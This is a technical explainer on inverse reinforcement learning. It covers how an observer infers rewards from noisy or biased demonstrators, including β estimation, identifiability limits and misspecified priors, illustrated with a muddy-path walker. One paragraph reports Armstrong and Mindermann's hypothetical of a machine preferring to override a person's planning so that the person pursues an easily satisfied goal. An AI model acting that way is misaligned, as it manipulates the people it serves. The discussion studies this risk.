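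Getting the details of the learning rule wrong mattered much less. Giles and Chan vary a parameter λ from 0, where the learner updates from the next reward and its current estimate of what follows, to 1, where it waits for the total that actually arrives. With a demonstrator at λ = 0.5, the observer gave the true reward at least 20% probability whether it assumed the correct λ or any other value from 0 to 0.8. The result fell to about the level of ignoring learning only when the two values of λ were far apart. As with short-sightedness, the right kind of model with a wrong parameter did better than the wrong kind of model. These learners all come from one family, though, and we don't yet know whether people learn in a similar way.

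Ignoring learning did the most damage in the earliest attempts, and the damage faded as the demonstrator settled. Giles and Chan take this as support for the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) have since proved a similar result for a learner whose estimates converge on the true rewards and who acts by the Boltzmann rule with a known β. An observer who ignores the learning and finds the reward that matches how often the learner has taken each action so far still has an average error that shrinks towards zero. If the learner's total error grows like the square root of time, so does the observer's, up to a logarithmic factor.

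The guarantee depends on the learner continuing to try inferior actions. An observer who knows only that the learner's average regret vanishes can learn which action is best but nothing general about the others. The same is true when the demonstrator is optimal.

### The same number of mistakes, three different results

How often a demonstrator departs from the model is a poor predictor of the damage. Suppose three walkers have w = 4, β = 1 and d = 2, so each would take the detour on 88% of mornings if they always followed the Boltzmann rule. The first chooses by coin toss on half of all mornings. The second fails to notice the pavement on half of all mornings and takes the mud. The third chooses by coin toss on the first 50 mornings, while getting to know the area, and follows the rule after that. The observer assumes that all three follow the Boltzmann rule. The table gives the observer's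 typical estimate of w for each walker, with the posterior's standard deviation.

| Walker | 100 mornings | 1,000 mornings | 10,000 mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin half the time | 2.80 ± 0.22 | 2.80 ± 0.07 | 2.80 ± 0.02 |
| Overlooks the pavement half the time | 1.76 ± 0.20 | 1.76 ± 0.06 | 1.76 ± 0.02 |
| Tosses a coin for the first 50 mornings | 2.80 ± 0.22 | 3.83 ± 0.09 | 3.98 ± 0.03 |

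The coin-tosser's noise moves the estimate towards 2, the point of indifference, but can't move it past 2. The observer is overconfident about the size of w but still recommends the right route at d = 2. The inattentive walker always errs in the same direction, so the estimate ends up on the wrong side of 2. After 100 mornings, the observer gives about 88% probability to the walker preferring the mud, and after 1,000 it gives over 99.9%. The newcomer looks just like the coin-tosser after 100 mornings, but the error in the estimate then shrinks faster than the posterior narrows, and by 10,000 mornings the interval contains the true value.

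Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, finds a similar divide when people compare options in pairs. If they pay equal attention to every pair, low attention only rescales the inferred reward, but uneven attention can reverse the ranking. Suppose A is worth 2, B 1 and C 0, and people prefer the better item in every pair, but the difference between B and C is much easier to see. If the log-odds are 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C and 0.5 for B over C, the best-fitting reward puts B above A, and more comparisons make the observer more confident in that wrong ranking. Attention seems to be uneven in practice. In data Xing analyses from 25 people judging the angles of bars, the most sensitive person responded six times as strongly to a given difference as the least sensitive. That figure combines the effects of eyesight, effort and attention, and judging angles is not the same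 as stating a preference.

As with the wrong β, an observer who watches the inattentive walker only at d = 2 cannot discover the error. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) makes the general point that a biased user of an AI system in one environment can be indistinguishable from an unbiased user in a rescaled one. Watching the walker at d = 3.5 would reveal the error, because the observer forecasts a detour on 15% of mornings and the inattentive walker takes it on 31%.

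## Inferring the demonstrator's rationality together with the reward

The observers in the muddy-path example have assumed a value of β, and a wrong value has moved their estimate of w. An observer can instead treat β as a second unknown, with a prior of its own. Bayes' rule then gives a joint posterior over both:

P(R, β | D) ∝ P(D | R, β) × P(R) × P(β)

To get a posterior over rewards alone, the observer integrates the joint posterior over β. The result is a mixture of the reward posteriors for each fixed β, weighted by the posterior probability of that β.

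### One junction gives a curve

The walker took the detour on 73 of 100 mornings at d = 2, which implies that β(w − 2) is about 1 but doesn't determine β and w separately. The pairs that fit lie on the curve w = 2 + 1/β, such as β = 1 with w = 3, β = 0.5 with w = 4, and β = 0.25 with w = 6.

Suppose the prior on w is flat and the prior on β is uniform from 0.25 to 2. The 95% credible interval for w then runs from about 2.4 to 6.3 and contains the true value, w = 4, whereas an observer certain that β = 1 reports 2.6 to 3.5. The variance of w is the sum of the variance that would remain if the observer knew β, which averages about 0.19, and the variance of the estimate of w across values of β, which is about 0.95. Observing more mornings at the same junction would remove the first part but not the second, so the interval never becomes narrower than about 2.5 to 5.8.

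Averaging over β widens the interval mostly upwards, whereas tempering widened it equally on both sides of 3. This is because every point on the curve has w above 2. A walker who takes the detour on most mornings must dislike the mud more than walking two steps, however erratic the walker is.

The priors determine how probability spreads along the curve. In this example the probability that β is below 0.5 rises from 14% to 33%, even though choices at a single junction cannot separate β from w. The flat prior on w causes the rise. At low β, a wider range of w values produces a detour rate near 73%, so more of the prior lies close to the curve there.

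The prior on β can change the robot's recommendation. The posterior mean of w is about 3.7, so when the detour takes 3.5 extra steps, the robot recommends it, which is right for a walker with w = 4. If the prior on β had run from 0.5 to 2, the mean would have been about 3.1 and the robot would have recommended the mud. Using only the most probable β instead of averaging over β is worse still. With the original priors, that value is 0.25, the lowest the prior allows, and the resulting 95% interval for w is 6 ± 1.8, which excludes the true value of 4.

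### Two junctions separate β from w

Suppose on other mornings the walker meets a junction with a three-step detour and takes it 62% of the time, which is log-odds of about 0.5. Then β(w − 2) = 1 and β(w − 3) = 0.5. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives β = 0.5, and then w = 4. This works because the observer knows that each step reduces the reward by 1, so one more step lowers the log-odds by β.

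The estimate of β is imprecise, however. With 100 choices at each junction, the two log-odds have standard deviations of 0.23 and 0.21, so their difference, which estimates β, has a standard deviation of 0.31. In about one repetition in twenty, the walker would take the longer detour more often than the shorter one, and the best fit would then be a β near zero with a very large w. Not knowing β also raises the standard deviation of w from 0.30 to 0.94. The joint posterior is lopsided as well, since w is about 3.5 when β = 0.8 but about 6.2 when β = 0.2.

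Choosing better junctions helps more than adding mornings. If the 200 choices come from detours of two and six steps, the standard deviation falls to 0.08 for β and 0.32 for w. An observer who already knew β would do no better on w with the same choices. The walker with w = 4 is indifferent at d = 4, so when the detours are equally far on either side of that point, an error in β no longer shifts the estimate of w. An observer does not know the point of indifference in advance but can find it roughly by changing the detour until the walker takes each route about half the time.

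### When the observer knows no penalty

If the step penalty c is also unknown, the log-odds become β(w − cd). The two junctions determine only the products βc = 0.5 and βw = 2, and more junctions would not separate β from c and w. Every β fits the choices equally well if c = 0.5/β and w = 2/β. The observer learns that the mud is as bad as four steps, but not β or the scale of the reward.

Many methods avoid this problem by fixing the scale of the reward. Brown and Niekum require the absolute values of the reward weights to sum to 1. For the walker, this gives c = 0.2, w = 0.8 and β = 2.5. Another common rule requires the weight vector to have length 1, which gives β of about 2.1 for the same choices. Brown and Niekum report that earlier researchers used β values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrators, and the usual default elsewhere is 1, but these values are not comparable unless the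 rewards have the same scale.

An observer can learn β itself only if the choice includes something of known value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a 2020 result by Bengs and Hüllermeier that β is not identifiable without a calibration reward, meaning a reward that the observer already knows. Money can serve as this known reward. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) considers a planner who learns people's costs by asking them to compare allocations that come with payments. A known payment enters the log-odds multiplied by the person's β. If offering the walker one dollar to take the detour raised the log-odds from 1 to 1.5, β would be 0.5 per dollar, and avoiding the mud would be worth four dollars to the walker. This method measures rewards in dollars, so it still does not allow comparisons between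 two people who value a dollar differently.

### Fitting β with a known reward

The fullest test of fitting β is *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022). Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues note that researchers usually leave β out, which sets it to 1, or use one fixed value for every kind of feedback. In their method's calibration phase, the person acts on a reward that the robot knows, and the robot finds the β that makes the person's behaviour most probable. The robot then holds that β fixed while it infers an unknown reward. Because the method uses a point estimate instead of averaging over β, the reward posterior does not reflect any remaining uncertainty about β. If the walker agreed to act for 20 mornings as though w were 4, at d = 2, the fitted β would have a standard deviation of about 0.25.

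Ghosal and colleagues used a 10-by-10 grid with tiles of four colours, each colour carrying a reward. People could give feedback by demonstrating a path, choosing the better of two paths, or pressing an emergency stop while the robot carried out a plan. The robot received five pieces of feedback on each of four calibration rewards, then five on the unknown reward. The researchers measured regret on a scale where 0 is the best policy and 1 is a random one.

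With simulated Boltzmann demonstrators who acted very noisily, the fitted β led to much lower regret than the default of 1 and did about as well as the true β. The simulated people in a further set of tests had a systematic bias as well as Boltzmann noise, so no value of β described them correctly. Fitting β to their demonstrations gave mixed results:

| Simulated bias | Effect of fitting β, compared with β = 1 |
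|---|---|
| Short-sightedness (a low discount factor) | Lower regret |
| Attending mainly to the most intense moment | Lower regret |
| Optimism or pessimism about chance events | No improvement |
| Short-sightedness and attention to intense moments together | Regret of 0.11 instead of 0.37; a robot that knew the biases had 0.05 |

Even where fitting β helped, a robot given the true bias often did much better. Fitting β also improved inference from short-sighted comparisons, though over a narrower range of discount factors. It made no significant difference for emergency stops.

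Ghosal and colleagues found that short-sighted people had nearly the same fitted β under every reward, so a value from the calibration phase carried over to the unknown reward. For optimists, the fitted β varied more across rewards. When the simulated discount factor was 0.1, the fitted β was stable and the Boltzmann model described the behaviour well, yet a robot using the fitted β still did worse than one that knew the bias, because nearly every candidate reward explained the behaviour equally well. A good fit therefore did not show that the inferred reward was right, just as it did not for the observer who assumed β = 1.

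The study also included seven people, who each saw five reward functions on screen in turn and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. To make demonstrating hard, the researchers had the agent slide around the grid and ran the interface at six steps a second. Ghosal and colleagues tested each reward with a β fitted on the other four. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not from comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly anyway. The largest gain came when the robot could choose which type of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). If these tests treated the 35 trials as independent, the p-values are somewhat too small, because each person contributed five trials.

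In that setting β affects both what the robot infers from an answer and which question it asks. A demonstration is a choice among a large number of paths, and an erratic person will often pick one that reveals little. A comparison can offer two paths that differ in what the robot is trying to learn about. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were more informative for erratic people and demonstrations for consistent ones, even when β was the same for both types of feedback. Researchers often collect demonstrations first and then refine the reward with comparisons, which could waste many questions on an erratic person.

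### Guessing too low or too high

Ghosal and colleagues advise underestimating β when no good estimate is available, partly because a high assumed β makes the robot give too much weight to mistakes. For example, a walker with w = 4 might cross the mud one morning at d = 2. Under the true w, that choice has a probability of 27% if the assumed β is 0.5, 12% if it is 1, and less than 0.005% if it is 5, so with a high assumed β a single mistake can nearly rule out the true reward.

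They also claim that if the person is optimal, the true reward fits the choices best whatever β the robot assumes, which would make a low guess for β safe. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann rule, which depends on the reward. The muddy path is a counterexample. An optimal walker with w = 2.1 always takes the two-step detour. For any positive β, a larger w makes the detour more probable, so the best-fitting w is the largest one the prior allows.

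Experiments nonetheless support the advice. When Ghosal and colleagues lowered the default β from 1 to 0.5 for short-sighted demonstrators, the default robot came closer to the fitted one, and when they raised it to 5, the gap widened. Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL, their variational method, in grid worlds with four values of β that ranged from random to near-optimal behaviour. They trained it on every combination of assumed and true β, using 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds, and measured how much less probability the learner gave to the best action than the demonstrator did. With little data, QVIRL did best when it assumed a less rational demonstrator than the real one. With more data, the effect of the assumed β became clearer, and a slight underestimate still did better than an overestimate.

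A low β gives each observed action less weight, which protects against inferring too much from a few demonstrations. That probably explains the result with one demonstration. However, the test scored predicted actions, not rewards.

Underestimating β can still lead to wrong choices in the walker example, where the observer knows the step penalty. If the walker has β = 0.5 and w = 4, assuming β = 1 gives w = 3, so the robot chooses wrongly for detours of between three and four steps and loses at most 1 each time. Assuming β = 0.25 gives w = 6, so the robot chooses wrongly for detours of between four and six steps and can lose up to 2 each time. In the grids of Ghosal and colleagues, all rewards have the same overall size, so assuming a low β mostly widens the posterior and has less effect on which policy looks best. They found that underestimating β increased the error in the reward values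 but hardly changed regret.

### A separate β for each person, situation or type of feedback

Someone may answer questions carefully but walk to work half asleep. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of behaviour, including corrections, instructions and switching a robot off, as Boltzmann choices from a set of options. If the observations are independent given the reward, their probabilities multiply, and each can have its own β:

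P(c₁, …, c_n | R) = Π_i exp(β_i R(c_i)) / Σ_c exp(β_i R(c)), where c runs over the options available for observation i.

Jeon and colleagues also derive the Boltzmann rule from the assumption that a person falls short of the best option by ε on average and is otherwise as random as possible. For a given reward and set of options, ε and β determine each other, and a larger ε means a lower β. For the walker with w = 4 at d = 2, an average loss of 0.54 per morning corresponds to β = 0.5.

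When the observer has data from many people, a hierarchical model treats each person's β as a draw from a population whose average and spread are also learned. This makes imprecise individual estimates more precise. Suppose walkers' β values average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Combining this with the estimate of 0.5 ± 0.31 from the two junctions gives about 0.58 ± 0.14. This estimate depends mostly on data from other people, so an unusually erratic walker would look closer to average than they are. The observer also needs to know the penalty in at least one case. If two walkers share the same unknown w and have log-odds of 1 and 0.5 at d = 2, the observer learns that the first is twice as consistent as the second but cannot determine w.

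Letting β vary by situation makes the reward harder to infer. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) gives each state its own β, so a person can be careful in some places and careless in others. The paper notes that a suitable cost function can already produce any distribution of behaviour without these extra parameters. For the walker, if β can differ between the two junctions, any w above 3 fits both detour rates exactly. For example, w = 3.5 fits if β is 0.67 at the two-step junction and 1 at the three-step junction. Only a prior that keeps the two values of β close together can recover w = 4.

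*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each reward feature its own rationality coefficient, because people who demonstrate a task may attend to some features and neglect others. The robot asks for extra demonstrations that focus on the neglected features, then infers one reward from both sets, with separate coefficients for each. For the extra demonstrations, the method sets the coefficients instead of inferring them, high for the features the person was asked about and low for the rest. If the person did not follow the request, the robot would be overconfident about the features it asked about.

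*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) lists two practical ways to estimate the competence of a person who rates options. One is maximum likelihood. The other divides a constant by the entropy of the person's recorded actions, since erratic people spread their choices more evenly. The entropy method doesn't require knowing the reward, but it would assign the same β to a walker with w = 3 and β = 1 as to one with w = 4 and β = 0.5, because both take the two-step detour on 73% of mornings.

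Bajgar and colleagues say that most current Bayesian IRL methods need the designer to specify β, and they leave learning it alongside the Q-values to future work. In 2017, Brown and Niekum also left the choice of β to later research. They pointed to a 2014 method by Zheng, Liu and Ni that learns β from many demonstrations of varying quality, and asked whether a similar method could work with only a few.

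### Unknown noise and consistent bias

Averaging over β protects the observer when the walker is Boltzmann-rational with unknown β, because the joint model then includes the true w and β, and with two junctions the posterior narrows around them. The table compares this case with two in which the walker is not Boltzmann-rational. All three walkers have w = 4. The first follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 0.5. The others are the coin-tosser and the inattentive walker from the last section, who have β = 1 when they follow the rule. The table shows where the estimates settle, with the posterior standard deviation after 10,000 mornings at d = 2 and 10,000 at d = 3.

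| Walker | w if the observer assumes β = 1 | w if the observer infers β | Inferred β |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 3.28 ± 0.02 | 4.00 ± 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Tosses a coin half the time | 3.17 ± 0.02 | 4.42 ± 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Overlooks the pavement half the time | 2.08 ± 0.01 | 1.23 ± 0.13 | 0.31 |

For the coin-tosser, inferring β cuts the error in w by about half, because random choices resemble choices made with a low β. The resemblance is not exact, so the interval eventually becomes too narrow here too. For the walker who overlooks the pavement, inferring β makes the estimate worse. At d = 2, it reverses the recommendation of the observer who assumed β = 1, who narrowly favored the detour. The interval is about ten times wider than that observer's, but the true value is still more than 20 standard deviations away.

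The inferred β is almost the same for these last two walkers, so a low β doesn't show whether the errors are random or biased in one direction. A low β can also mean that the reward function lacks a feature the person cares about. Two junctions cannot reveal the problem, because the model has two unknowns and can fit both detour rates exactly. A third junction could reveal it. If the detour there is six steps, the joint model predicts that the inattentive walker will take it on 18% of mornings, but the walker takes it on 6%.

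## Inferring the demonstrator's biases as well, and why data alone cannot do it

An observer who infers β along with the reward still assumes that the walker sees the path as it is. Suppose walker A has β = 0.5 and w = 4 and judges distances correctly, while walker B has β = 1 and w = 2 but perceives every detour as half its real length. The log-odds of taking a detour of length d are 0.5 × (4 − d) for A and 1 × (2 − d/2) for B. Both equal 2 − d/2, so the two walkers take any given detour with the same probability, and observing more junctions cannot distinguish them. An observer who infers w and β but does not allow for misperception reports w = 4 for both, with an interval that narrows as more mornings are observed.

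The difference matters when the detour takes between two and four steps. At three steps, A is better off taking the pavement, while B is better off walking through the mud. A robot that believes w = 4 sends B along the pavement, and B loses 1 unit of reward every morning.

Adding the misperception to the model as a third unknown does not make the reward identifiable. Let κ be the fraction of the detour's length that the walker perceives, so that the log-odds are β(w − κd). As with an unknown step penalty, the choices determine only the ratio w/κ = 4. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring travel preferences, notes more generally that a learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out.

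The choices do not even establish that B is making a mistake. Someone who knows the distances but minds each step half as much as the observer assumes would also have log-odds of 2 − d/2 with β = 1 and w = 2. A three-step detour is worth taking for that person, so the robot should not interfere.

### Every reward fits some way of planning

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes the general form of this problem using a planner, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of a person's rationality, errors and biases. A planner and a reward are compatible with the person if the planner turns that reward into the person's policy. A demonstrator model is a planner that the observer has chosen in advance.

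Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output that policy. They also assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every state, so the trouble does not come from a shortage of data. In Bayesian terms, the probability of a policy given a reward is

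P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p), where p runs over all planners,

and this has no value until the observer supplies P(p). Watching a correctly modelled demonstrator in more environments can shrink a reward's equivalence class, but it does nothing to remove this ambiguity.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Everitt and others, which implies that for any policy a robot adopts, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible. This is a worst case over all reward functions, and a prior would normally give most of them little weight.

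### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Statisticians often avoid results of this kind by giving simpler hypotheses more prior probability. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. They first show that no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because applying the pair's planner to its reward produces the policy and takes only a little extra code.

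But a short program can also turn the policy into absurd pairs of planner and reward. In one, the walker wants nothing and the planner simply outputs the walker's usual choices. In another, the reward is 1 for whatever the walker does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. A third reverses the sign of that reward and has the planner pick the action with the lowest immediate reward. All three are therefore almost as simple as the simplest explanation available.

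Reversing the signs of both the reward and β in a sensible pair also adds little complexity. Walker A could gain 4 from the mud and 1 from each extra step, with β = −0.5, which makes worse options more likely. The log-odds are −0.5 × (d − 4), which is again 2 − d/2. A robot that accepted this explanation would seek out mud.

The last step of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is a conjecture that any pair people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify details that the policy leaves open. For example, irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine, and a reasonable pair has to specify how much of each shift is error. People's judgments about this differ between cultures and individuals, and one person's judgments can change with the order of the questions.

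This step is open to doubt. The shortest program that reproduces someone's behaviour in every situation might already compute plans from what the person wants, and a reasonable pair would then only need to label parts of that program. The disagreements that Armstrong and Mindermann cite suggest that the labels carry information, but they don't show how much.

If the conjecture failed, the reversed pair would remain. Its complexity is only "comparable" to the original's, though, and a ten-bit difference gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 under a prior that halves with each extra bit. A simplicity prior might therefore strongly favour either the right sign or the wrong one, depending on the programming language used to measure complexity, and observing more behaviour would not change the odds.

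Armstrong and Mindermann consider other measures of simplicity. Counting running time does not remove the absurd pairs. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward does not remove them either, because one of the two is trivial in each absurd pair. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude these three pairs, but one could get around this by dividing the states into two groups and using a different absurd pair in each.

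### Assumptions that have to come from elsewhere

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation cannot supply them. They point out that people constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few simple ones will be enough for the observer to infer the rest from data.

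The known step penalty in the muddy-path example is an assumption of this kind. Because it makes steps undesirable, it rules out the mud-loving walker with a negative β, but it does not distinguish A from B.

The interpretation of behaviour that a machine has influenced also depends on the assumptions. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a machine that can override a person's policy so that the person perfectly pursues some new reward. The person's behaviour could then mean that they are still rational and have a reward that includes the new goal, or that their reward is unchanged and the machine has overridden their planning. A machine that gives the first explanation even a small probability may prefer to override the person, since it can pick a new goal that is very easy to satisfy.

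Looking inside the decision-maker might provide evidence that behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who calls Bob's bet at poker with a strong hand. She may want to win and have estimated her odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the better hand. If we could read her decision procedure, we could see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner. But we would need to know what the parts of the procedure represent, which is hard to work out for a human brain.

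A choice involving a known reward is a more practical source of evidence. Suppose the mud is impassable on some mornings, and the walkers must take either the four-step detour or a tram with a known penalty of 3. A's log-odds of taking the tram are 0.5 × (4 − 3) = 0.5, so A takes it 62% of the time. B perceives only two steps, so B's log-odds are 1 × (2 − 3) = −1, and B takes it 27% of the time. If earlier mornings have fixed the log-odds on the path, a hundred tram choices would determine w with a standard deviation of about 0.55 for A and 0.15 for B.

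This relies on the walker perceiving the tram's penalty correctly. Someone with β = 1 and w = 2 who perceives both the steps and the tram's penalty at half their true size has log-odds of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, the same as A.

Economists have found the same limits in models of choice over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces to the 1990s the result that behaviour alone is not enough to recover a person's discount factor, reward and beliefs together. Beliefs become easier to infer when the reward is known, as in its example of a player serving in a game, who earns 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Even then, the method needs restrictions on the form the beliefs can take.

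### Writing particular biases into the model

Demonstrator models can be made more realistic by adding detail by hand or by learning the model from data (Skalse and Abate, 2023). *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) is an early example of the first approach. Its posterior covers a person's utilities, beliefs about the world, degree of noise and type of discounting. A person may discount hyperbolically, dividing the utility of an outcome at delay t by 1 + kt, where k is another unknown. Such a person can prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, and then take the $100 on day 30. Sophisticated discounters foresee these reversals, while naive ones don't.

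In one example, someone walking towards a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and stops there. The model infers either that the person's choices are very noisy or that they are a naive discounter who prefers the café, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts. In another, someone takes a long way round to the café and passes a closed noodle shop. The posterior includes both the possibility that they are a sophisticated discounter avoiding the doughnuts and the possibility that they wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was shut.

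In a third example, the person makes three trips, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, whereas a model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues showed the trips to 50 people, and 54% also thought the person preferred the café. They report a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, but that is about one standard error for 50 people giving one answer each, so the real share could easily be below half.

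Agreement with human judges tests whether the model shares people's normative assumptions, but it doesn't show that 0.59 is a calibrated probability. That figure also depends on the prior, and rises as the prior probability of heavy noise falls. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgment as a priority.

### Learning mistaken beliefs from known tasks

Walker B has a false belief about what an action leads to. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, learn such beliefs from behaviour. They assume that a person acts nearly optimally, with Boltzmann-like noise, under the transition dynamics the person believes in. First, the person performs tasks whose rewards the observer knows, and the method finds the believed dynamics that make the person's actions most probable. It then holds those beliefs fixed while inferring the reward in new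 tasks.

Knowing the rewards is not enough to infer what a person believes their actions do. With a single task, the best fit may be that the person expects every action to lead straight to the goal, which makes any action look sensible. One remedy Reddy and colleagues use is to observe several tasks with different goals, so that the same beliefs have to explain the person's behavior in all of them. The other is to assume that people only mix up the effects of the available actions. For example, someone may think the left button does what the right one does, but not that it does something no button can do.

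In a simulated grid, standard IRL was ineffective at learning rewards from a demonstrator with false beliefs, while a method that used known tasks recovered them accurately. A variant that learned the reward and the beliefs together, without known tasks, did better than chance but much worse than the full method.

They also tested the approach on 12 people playing Lunar Lander. The players acted as though gravity were weaker than it was, and the learned beliefs described a slower game. The researchers then used those beliefs to infer where each player was trying to go, and the software chose an action that would get there. With this help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed less. This is evidence that the model was useful, but not that the inferred beliefs were right. The craft also flew 30% slower on average, which might make the game easier whatever a player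 believes.

The method assumes that beliefs stay fixed. *From Observation to Intervention* models people whose confirmation bias weakens negative feedback and pulls their experience towards what they already expect. With positive probability, such a person chooses an inferior option forever, so waiting for them to settle down does not solve the problem. The paper proves that a block of interventions with a known reward of zero makes the bias identifiable. This probably works because the observer then knows what the person experienced and can attribute any change in belief that the experience does not explain to the bias.

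### Learning the whole planner

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid specifying a bias. They trained a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy, then searched for rewards that would make the network reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they had to add assumptions. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments, and either that the observer knows the reward in some tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

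To use the second alternative, they first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together. They tested this on randomly generated mazes with 12 simulated demonstrators. Six had no random noise (one optimal and five biased), and the other six were the same demonstrators with Boltzmann noise added. The table averages the results for all 12. Reward is what a perfect planner earns by pursuing the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

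| Method | Reward, noise-free demonstrators | Reward, noisy demonstrators | Actions predicted in new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to imitate an optimal planner | 87% | 47% | 59% |
| Network trained to imitate a Boltzmann planner | 75% | 85% | 59% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 60% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% | 61% |
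| Planner and rewards learned together, no such start | 3% | 3% | 69% |
| Exact planning without a network, demonstrator assumed near-optimal | 96% | 48% | 24% |

The method without a near-optimal start predicted actions best but inferred nearly worthless rewards. Its score was the same for all 12 demonstrators, which suggests that the network had learned their behaviour and that the rewards carried almost no information about their goals. Exact planning predicted actions worst but, for noise-free demonstrators, inferred the best rewards. Choosing between these methods by predictive accuracy would therefore select the worst reward.

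Shah and colleagues conclude that the inaccuracy of neural planners outweighs the benefit of learning the bias, but their averages are more mixed. Exact planning beat the learned planners by nine points on noise-free demonstrators but lost to them by about 40 points on noisy ones. They did not test an exact planner with a fitted β, which might have closed much of that gap. Each experiment used 8,000 demonstrations, none from real people.

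### What a family of biases does for calibration

Suppose an observer treats κ as unknown, with a uniform prior from 0.25 to 1.25 and flat priors on w and β. The table shows the 95% interval for w after very many mornings at d = 2 and d = 3. The third walker overlooks the pavement half the time. The fourth has β = 0.5 and notices only half of the mud when choosing.

| Walker | True w | Observer infers w and β | Observer infers w, β and κ |
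|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Shrinks to 4 | 1.1 to 4.9 |
| B | 2 | Shrinks to 4 | 1.1 to 4.9 |
| Overlooks the pavement half the time | 4 | Shrinks to 1.23 | 0.34 to 1.51 |
| Notices half of the mud | 8 | Shrinks to 4 | 1.1 to 4.9 |

Inferring κ fixes the observer's overconfidence about B. The interval stops narrowing once the choices have determined the ratio of w to κ, and it contains the true w 95% of the time for walkers whose biases follow the prior. However, the observer learns less about A, who has no bias. The interval's final width comes entirely from the prior on κ. If that prior ran from 0.75 to 1.25, the interval would be 3.05 to 4.95 and would exclude B's true w however long the observer watched.

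The last two walkers fall outside the family, so the wider model fails for them too. A third junction could reveal the one who overlooks the pavement, but nothing on the path could reveal the one who misses half the mud, because that walker makes exactly the same choices as A and B.

Inference over a larger family of hypotheses is still limited to the hypotheses it includes. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, infer a person's intent as a short computer program that sets a robot's goals and constraints. Their likelihood allows for Boltzmann noise in both the choice of plan and its execution. Many programs can explain the same demonstration, so they use a model trained on images and text to propose plausible ones, which acts as a prior. The method raised success rates in new scenes by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 after three,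 compared with planning methods that lacked the rationality model. But the posterior covers only the proposed programs, so any other intent has zero probability.

Some methods report sets instead of probabilities. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, builds on Afriat's theorem, which gives an exact test of whether any utility function explains a buyer's purchases at different prices. If one does, the method returns a set of them. The test can reject the whole family of utility maximisers, which a posterior confined to that family cannot do. But a buyer who always overrates a useless medicine can pass, because a utility function that values the medicine explains the purchases. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions remain possible in a changed environment, given every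 model of the world that an agent might hold. For A and B, the equivalent would be to list both walkers' likely choices after someone shows them a map. At d = 2, A would still take the detour 73% of the time, while B would take it only half the time if the map corrected the mistake.

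## Wrong priors and missing reward features

An observer can model the demonstrator perfectly and still infer the wrong reward, because it must also choose a prior and a list of reward features. The prior may give the true reward very little probability, or the list may omit something the demonstrator cares about, so that no candidate reward is the true one. More data eventually corrects for a bad prior wherever the demonstrator's choices are informative about the reward, but it cannot add a missing feature.

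### A prior in the wrong place

Suppose a walker has β = 1 and w = 3, and the observer knows β. The observer expects people to be nearly indifferent to mud, so its prior on w is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25. The true value is eight standard deviations above the mean. The table shows the typical 95% interval for w at d = 2, and how often such intervals contain 3 over repeated trials.

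| Mornings | Typical 95% interval for w | Intervals that contain w = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.86 to 2.48 | Almost none |
| 1,000 | 2.72 to 2.98 | About 40% |
| 10,000 | 2.94 to 3.03 | 89% |
| 100,000 | 2.98 to 3.01 | 94% |

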